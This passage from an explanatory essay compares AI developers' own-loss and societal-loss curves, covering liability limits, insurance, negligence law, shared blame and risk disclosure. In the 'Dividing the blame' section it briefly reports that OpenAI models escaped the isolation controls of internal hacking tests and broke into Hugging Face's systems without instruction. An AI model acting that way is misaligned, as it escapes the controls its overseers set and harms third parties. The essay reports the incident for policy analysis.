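| B: cyberattack | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $13 million | $18.5 million |
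| C: epidemic | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $50 million | $1.92 billion |
| Total | | | $83 million | $1.96 billion |

The developer's average loss is about one twenty-fourth of society's. The two curves are close at first. Each year, there is a 1.1% chance that the developer loses at least $1.3 billion and the same chance that society loses at least $1.85 billion. But at a probability of 0.1%, the own-loss curve ends at $50 billion, while the societal-loss curve continues to $1.92 trillion.

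Each death in the cyberattack adds $5 million to the developer's loss. In the epidemic, the economic damage alone is ten times the developer's $50 billion in assets, so the developer loses all $50 billion however many people die. Even in a disaster with no economic damage, 10,000 deaths would cost the developer all its assets, and further deaths would not increase its loss.

This removes any financial reason for the developer to make the epidemic less deadly. Suppose a stockpile of vaccines would cut the deaths to 20,000 and the damage to $100 billion, which would be worth about $1.5 billion a year to society. The claims would still come to $200 billion, four times the developer's assets, so the stockpile would save the developer nothing. A safeguard that halved the chance of the epidemic would save the developer only $25 million a year, compared with $960 million for society.

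The invented terms probably overstate what victims could collect. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, such as the income a restaurant loses when an epidemic keeps customers at home. If there were only a 25% chance that courts held the developer liable for the cyberattack or the epidemic, its average loss would fall from $83 million to about $36 million a year. But the terms omit the losses when customers leave or regulators suspend the service, which can exceed the payments to families, as they did for Boeing.

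### Why a limit on payment weakens the incentive to take care

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes because they exceed its assets and insurance. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect on safety in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem". Suppose a company spends x on safety, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, h is the harm and W is the company's wealth. Society is best off if the company chooses x to minimise

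x + p(x) × h.

If the company must pay for any accident it causes, a rule called strict liability, it will instead minimise

x + p(x) × min(h, W).

When the harm h is greater than W, the most the company can pay, the company treats the accident as if it did only W of harm and spends too little on preventing it. Poppe's conclusion that liability brings a company's interests closer to public safety is therefore weaker for such accidents.

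Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company owes nothing if it took reasonable care. Suppose the safeguard that halves the chance of the epidemic costs $40 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer would not buy it, because it would save only $25 million a year. Under a negligence rule, if courts treated the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would free the developer from all liability for the epidemic and save an average of $50 million a year. The developer would then buy it, unless its assets were below $40 billion. The negligence rule has this effect only if the developer can tell in advance what courts will consider reasonable, which is hard with a new technology.

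There is also evidence from outside AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs that companies took less care when they could not pay for the harm. One of these studies, on oil and gas drilling, found that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem.

### Could AI developers pay $20 billion?

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks whether AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that amount because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company.

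Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout thinks that sum would probably bankrupt smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and possibly Anthropic. OpenAI might raise the money from investors, or its investors might rush to sell their shares. He considers xAI safer because Elon Musk backs it and it controls a large supercomputer. These judgments rest on finances from mid-2025 or earlier, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, so they may no longer hold for individual start-ups.

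The choice of $20 billion matters more. It reflects what insurers can pay, not how much harm AI could do. At $5 million per death, it covers 4,000 deaths if there is no other damage. The smallest epidemic in Righetti's study kills 10,000 people, or $50 billion at that price. The developer's epidemic creates $1 trillion of claims, more than the net assets of any of the four large companies. A company can therefore pass Trout's test and still be judgment-proof for the largest disasters on the curve.

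Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. He doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. He also notes that the simple model leaves out the future profits a company would lose in bankruptcy. This criticism is fair, because the owners of a growing company may have much more to lose than its current assets. Even so, their loss has a limit, and once they reach it, further deaths cost them nothing more.

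### What insurance covers

Insurance can reduce the developer's loss without reducing the harm. If the developer had $1 billion of cover, the cyberattack would cost it $0.3 billion plus premiums, instead of $1.3 billion. In the epidemic, the same cover would let the victims collect $51 billion instead of $50 billion, but the developer would still lose everything. It therefore has no financial reason to insure against claims it could never pay, and Trout argues that governments would have to require that insurance.

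Existing policies probably cover most of the small accidents that AI causes, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information. Few policies mention AI, and courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. But insurers are adding more exclusions as losses mount. In late 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, was preparing optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. An own-loss curve that assumes the developer's insurer will pay can therefore become wrong when the policy comes up for renewal.

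Catastrophes are already mostly uninsured. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for each incident. If the limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that the AI companies own together. The insurer could charge riskier companies more, so companies would pay part of the cost of a disaster every year through their premiums. For the invented developer, however, $20 billion of cover against the epidemic would cost only about $20 million a year at a fair price. That is about 1% of society's average loss from the epidemic, which is $1.92 billion a year.

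### Nuclear power's legal limit

The law caps what nuclear power companies owe for an accident, whether or not they go bankrupt. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited liability for an accident to $560 million, or 8% of the property damage Brookhaven estimated that year. The government was to provide $500 million of that $560 million.

Today the money comes from the industry. Each site has $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress decides whether and how to compensate victims. At $5 million each, the 3,400 deaths in Brookhaven's estimate would use up the whole amount, leaving nothing for property damage.

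The cap also protects the company's remaining assets from victims' claims. In return, victims can count on a known sum, whereas Character.AI's creditors have to share whatever an auction raises.

Sharing the cost also means that each company's own-loss curve has to include accidents at its competitors' plants, because a reactor owner can lose $166 million from an accident at somebody else's plant. That gives each company a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an organisation to inspect its members' plants, although fear of stricter regulation was probably a stronger motive than the shared payments.

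## Should a developer's curve count harm to other people and to humanity?

Congress made each reactor owner help pay for accidents at other companies' plants, which gave owners a reason to worry about those accidents. AI developers have no such arrangement. The hypothetical developer loses $83 million in an average year, while society loses $1.96 billion, so a curve of the developer's own losses leaves out nearly all the harm. Whether the curve should include that harm depends on what it is used for.

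### The case for counting only the company's losses

Companies mostly use exceedance curves to decide how much money to keep in reserve and how much insurance to buy. EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the invented developer adopted that standard, it would reserve $1.3 billion, the cost of the cyberattack, using its own-loss curve, or $1.85 billion using the societal-loss curve. The extra $550 million would be held for claims that nobody could bring, when the developer could have spent it on safeguards.

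An insurer has no use for the larger figure either, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. The societal curve reaches $1.92 trillion at a probability of 0.1%, more than any company can hold in reserve.

A developer also has no public mandate to decide what a stranger's life is worth, and it has an interest in setting the value low. The US Department of Transportation, by contrast, publishes its reasons when it prices a death and answers to elected politicians.

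Expressing public harm in money could even make it easier to excuse. Suppose the developer's model earns $3 billion a year in profit. A manager with a societal-loss curve could argue that the model is worth releasing because its profit exceeds the average loss of $1.96 billion, even though an average of about 100 people a year would die and most of them would get none of the profit. A safety framework with a fixed limit on risk rules out that argument. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model unless the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

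These are good reasons to leave other people's losses out of the calculation of reserves, but weaker reasons to leave them out of everything else. A limit determines which models a company may release, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on safeguards once the risk is below the limit. If the only dollar figures available are the company's own losses, that decision will probably be based on them.

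### The barge and the missing attendant

One argument for counting everyone's losses is that a curve limited to the developer's own losses assigns zero value to safeguards that save lives after the developer is already bankrupt, such as the vaccine stockpile. Another is that, under negligence law, companies have long been expected to weigh harm to other people against the cost of preventing it.

The best-known statement of that idea comes from a court case about an accident in New York harbour in January 1944. A tug's crew was adjusting the lines holding a row of barges when the barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss because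 the attendant had no excuse for being away during working hours.

Hand, an appeals judge, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the size L of the resulting injury and the burden B of taking precautions. The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L.

The Anna C's owner was trying to recover its own loss, but Hand worked out the owner's duty by asking when it would have been liable for damage to other ships.

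The safeguard that would prevent the developer's cyberattack costs $16 million a year, and P is 1%. At $14.2 million per death, L is $1.85 billion and P × L is $18.5 million, so the developer is negligent if it goes without the safeguard. At $5 million per death, roughly what the developer would have to pay a family, L is $1.3 billion and P × L is $13 million, so going without the safeguard is not negligent. Hand's formula counts other people's losses, but its result depends on the dollar value given to a death. Hand did not have to choose that value, because the Anna C case was about a lost barge and its cargo of flour.

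The formula works only when applied to one precaution at a time. Suppose the developer can halve the chance of the epidemic for $40 million a year, and then halve it again for another $1.2 billion. The first step easily passes because it prevents $960 million of expected harm, but the second fails because it prevents only $480 million. Someone who tested the two together would compare $1.24 billion of cost with $1.44 billion of benefit and wrongly conclude that the developer had to take both.

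L, the loss in the negligence test, is the whole injury, including the part that the company could never pay for. Under this test, the developer pays only if a court finds that it should have taken more care, and that finding depends on how much harm everyone stood to suffer. Even if the curve counts only the company's losses, the developer's lawyers therefore need to estimate the loss to society first.

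But judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, not to apply the formula. The developer must also owe the victims a duty of care, which OpenAI denies in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. So the formula is good evidence that harm to strangers counts in law, but weaker evidence that a court would hold an AI developer liable for all of it.

### Duty of care, double materiality and charters

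The non-profit DoCRA Council has turned the same idea into a method for cybersecurity teams. DoCRA Council's *Duty of Care Risk Analysis Standard* (2021) asks organisations to choose safeguards that protect others from harm without placing an unreasonable burden on themselves. An earlier version, DoCRA Council's *Duty of Care Risk Analysis Standard* (2018), argues that judges and regulators already weigh harm to others against the burden of safeguards, which conventional risk analysis had neglected to do. The standard has limited authority, since DoCRA Council's *The DoCRA Standard* offers the 2021 text as a draft that the council's board has yet to approve.

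EU law on sustainability reporting applies a principle called double materiality. A company covered by the rules must report on an issue if it could significantly affect the company's finances, or if the company's activities could significantly affect people or the environment. Under the reporting standards, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, how widely it spreads and how hard it is to put right, and a company cannot leave out a severe threat to human rights just because it is unlikely. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt companies with 1,000 or fewer employees or no more than €450 million in yearly turnover.

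Neither the standard nor the EU rule supports adding everyone's losses into a single curve. The EU rule has companies assess harm to themselves separately from harm to others, and it does not require them to put a monetary value on deaths.

Public agencies come closer to a single total. In a 2019 article for ISACA, Jack Freund, who co-wrote a textbook on the FAIR method, urged agencies to include the value of a statistical life (VSL) when they estimate losses from cyberattacks. If ransomware shuts down a city's services, Freund would count the harm to residents who lose their homes or can't buy medicine as well as the city's repair bill. He thinks officials would respond better if they were told that a weakness exposes residents to $5 million to $10 million of harm a year than if they were told it is "high risk".

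That is sensible advice for a city, which exists to serve its residents and fails at that purpose when it harms them. A private company can argue that serving strangers is not its purpose, but that argument is harder to make if its charter mentions them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's stated mission also mentions all of humanity.

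A company that has promised this can hardly say it has no mandate to consider strangers' deaths. But a duty to balance interests leaves open how much weight each should get, and outsiders have little power to enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so the family of someone who died in an epidemic could not.

### Two curves, never added together

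The remaining option is to draw both curves and keep them separate. Adding them would count many losses twice, because most of what the developer pays after a disaster goes to people whose losses are already on the societal curve. The cyberattack costs the developer $1.3 billion and society $1.85 billion, but adding these to get $3.15 billion would overstate the total loss.

The table compares what the developer would do under each of the two curves. "Others save" is the reduction in other people's losses that the developer would not have compensated. The last column uses a weight w, the value the developer places on a dollar of those losses compared with a dollar of its own. The developer adopts a measure if its own saving plus w times the others' saving is more than the cost. All amounts are yearly averages.

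| Measure | Cost | Developer saves | Others save | Developer adopts it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare servers that prevent the outage | $15 million | $20 million | 0 | always |
| Safeguard against the cyberattack | $16 million | $13 million | $5.5 million | w is above 0.54 |
| Safeguard that halves the chance of the epidemic | $40 million | $25 million | $935 million | w is above 0.016 |
| Vaccine stockpile | $100 million | 0 | $1.54 billion | w is above 0.065 |
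| Contracts that leave customers to pay for the outage | $1 million | $20 million | −$20 million | w is below 0.95 |

A developer that looks only at its own curve has a w of zero. Either the servers or the new contracts would remove the outage's $20 million from its curve, so it would choose the contracts, which cost $14 million less but only move the loss to its customers. A developer that counts everyone's losses equally has a w of 1 and would buy everything except the new contracts.

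Between these extremes, the decision about the largest risk barely depends on w. A developer that counted each dollar of strangers' losses as only two cents would still pay to halve the chance of the epidemic. The decision about the cyberattack depends more on w, so the managers would have to decide how much they care about other people's losses. Drawing two curves helps them see when a decision depends on w, but they still have to choose its value.

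Lenders and insurers need the own-loss curve, while a regulator or outside safety auditor needs the societal one. The company's directors should see both side by side. If the safety team has the societal curve but the finance department sets the budget from the own-loss curve, the developer will in practice behave as if w were zero.

Investors might want the societal curve too. Harm that a company doesn't pay for today can become a liability if courts or legislators change the rules. The gap between the two curves shows roughly how much the company could lose.

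### Dividing the blame

An AI developer rarely causes a disaster by itself. In the cyberattack, criminals choose the target, another company may host the model, and a hospital may have left its software unpatched. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. It also describes a case with no criminal to blame, in which OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

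For the own-loss curve, the developer's share of the blame is a legal question. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the fault for the cyberattack to the criminals, 25% to the developer and 15% to the hospital. Some American states limit each defendant to its share, so the developer would pay 25% of $1.3 billion, or $325 million. Others let victims collect the full amount from any one defendant. The criminals have vanished, so in those states the developer could pay most or all of the $1.3 billion.

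Using such shares on the societal curve would lead to bad decisions. Suppose four parties could each prevent the cyberattack for $5 million a year, and each counts a quarter of the $18.5 million in expected harm, or about $4.6 million. None would act, although any one of them could prevent the full $18.5 million in expected harm by spending $5 million. When deciding on safeguards, each party should therefore count all the harm that its own action would prevent.

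The drawback is that different companies' figures can no longer be added together. If the attack needed both the model and the unpatched software, the developer and the hospital could each have prevented all of it, so adding their two curves would count the same 60 deaths twice. A regulator who wants a national total needs either each company's share of the harm or a single estimate for the whole industry. OpenAI avoids dividing up the harm by asking only whether a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster. That test can bring a harm within its framework, but it doesn't determine how much of the harm to put on a curve.

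### Harm that a rival would have caused anyway

Suppose three developers offer equally capable models without safeguards, and the chance of the epidemic is 0.1% a year. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance stays at 0.1%, because criminals would use a competitor's. If all three withdraw, it falls to 0.01%. Together, the three models therefore add $1.73 billion a year to society's expected loss, but each developer could truthfully say that its own model makes no difference and so count zero harm.

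One way to divide that sum is to imagine the developers withdrawing in a random order. Only the last withdrawal reduces the risk, and each of the three developers is equally likely to be last, so each gets a third of the harm, or about $576 million a year. Economists call this share a Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't show what would happen if one company withdrew alone.

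OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a different baseline. For OpenAI to track a risk closely, the harm must, among other criteria, be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools available in, say, 2021 and without frontier AI. That baseline excludes rivals' frontier models, so OpenAI could not dismiss the epidemic by pointing to its competitors. But if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements, provided that it publicly discloses the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

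Companies also use the argument to explain why they won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's share filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

The rival baseline is right for estimating what changes if this company acts alone, but wrong for deciding whether to join an agreement, because its benefit comes from several companies acting together. In the example, a developer with only the first figure would see no reason to sign a pact that prevents $1.73 billion of expected harm a year.

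### Lives that AI saves

If a curve counts the people AI kills, a developer could reasonably ask for credit for the people AI saves. Suppose researchers use the invented developer's model to find treatments that save 500 lives every year. The model also causes 100.6 deaths in an average year, so on balance it saves about 400 lives.

That is a strong argument for releasing the model, but subtracting the 500 lives saved from the curve would hide the cyberattack. A year with the attack would count as a gain of 440 lives, and the chance of a year with any net deaths would fall from 1.1% to 0.1%. But the attack would kill 60 people whether or not the treatments existed, and the safeguard against it would save them in either case.

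A developer should count the benefits in a decision only to the extent that the decision changes them. If strict screening of users prevented nine expected deaths but delayed research that would have saved two people, the developer should count the screening as saving seven. If the screening had no effect on research, the 500 lives would be irrelevant to the decision.

The people saved are also mostly not the people harmed. If a hospital cures 500 patients a year and kills one through carelessness, the cures don't weaken the family's claim. A public regulator could still prefer a world with the model to one without it. It makes sense to report the lives the model saves as a separate estimate next to the curve, with evidence as good as the developer would want for the deaths.

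### Who should choose the price?

To draw an own-loss curve, a developer only has to predict how much it would pay for a death through courts and settlements. A societal-loss curve requires somebody to choose a value for a death, and a developer that wanted to avoid paying for the cyberattack safeguard would only have to choose a value below $10 million, the point at which the safeguard breaks even.

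Using an official value removes most of that freedom, but a developer with users around the world could still choose among the official values of many countries. A regulator could require every developer to use the same value, together with a low and a high one. It could also require developers to report expected deaths and economic damage separately. Governments have motives too, as the EPA's retreat from pricing clean air suggests, and the separate figures would still be usable if policy changed.

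### What developers disclose

Anthropic's share filing is the most detailed public account of what could go wrong at an AI developer. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

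Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing lists the company's candour as a risk, since plaintiffs could use its public statements about AI's dangers in court. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 risks from AI and finds that the filing leaves out several of them. One is the loss of skill among people who rely on AI, such as doctors in Poland. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm to everybody else.

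US securities law requires companies to disclose the risks that make an investment speculative, so a share filing is designed to cover the company's own losses. It would be unfair to read the omission of harm to other people as indifference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor can lose only the price of the shares, so extinction and an ordinary bankruptcy would count as the same loss on the investor's curve.

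The filing also gives some idea of the most Anthropic itself could lose. Mowshowitz puts its cash and similar assets at $131 billion, more than six times the sudden liability that Trout thought in 2025 might bankrupt it. At $5 million per death, that would cover 26,200 deaths if the company owed nothing else, but it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

Public harm appears instead in safety documents, most of which have no curve. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and an exceedance curve needs both estimates. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out tiers that describe what a model can do, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. Tiers are easier to test than probabilities, and OpenAI treats a single set of test results as the least a model can do. The tiers don't show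 how many people might die or how much a safeguard would reduce that number.

OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and incident investigation.

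A safety case and a societal-loss curve could work together. A limit on the curve would define "acceptably safe", for example as a yearly chance below 0.5% of 50 or more deaths. The developer would then have to explain in the safety case why it believes its estimate of that chance. Without such a limit, a developer can argue carefully and still choose for itself what counts as acceptable.

The next documents may come from a White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies plan to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates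 in January for control standards and board reviews.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. An auditor checks a company against a standard, and a developer could pass a risk-management audit while counting only the risk to itself. The January standards could prevent this by requiring each company to estimate deaths and damage to other people and show its board those estimates beside its own losses.
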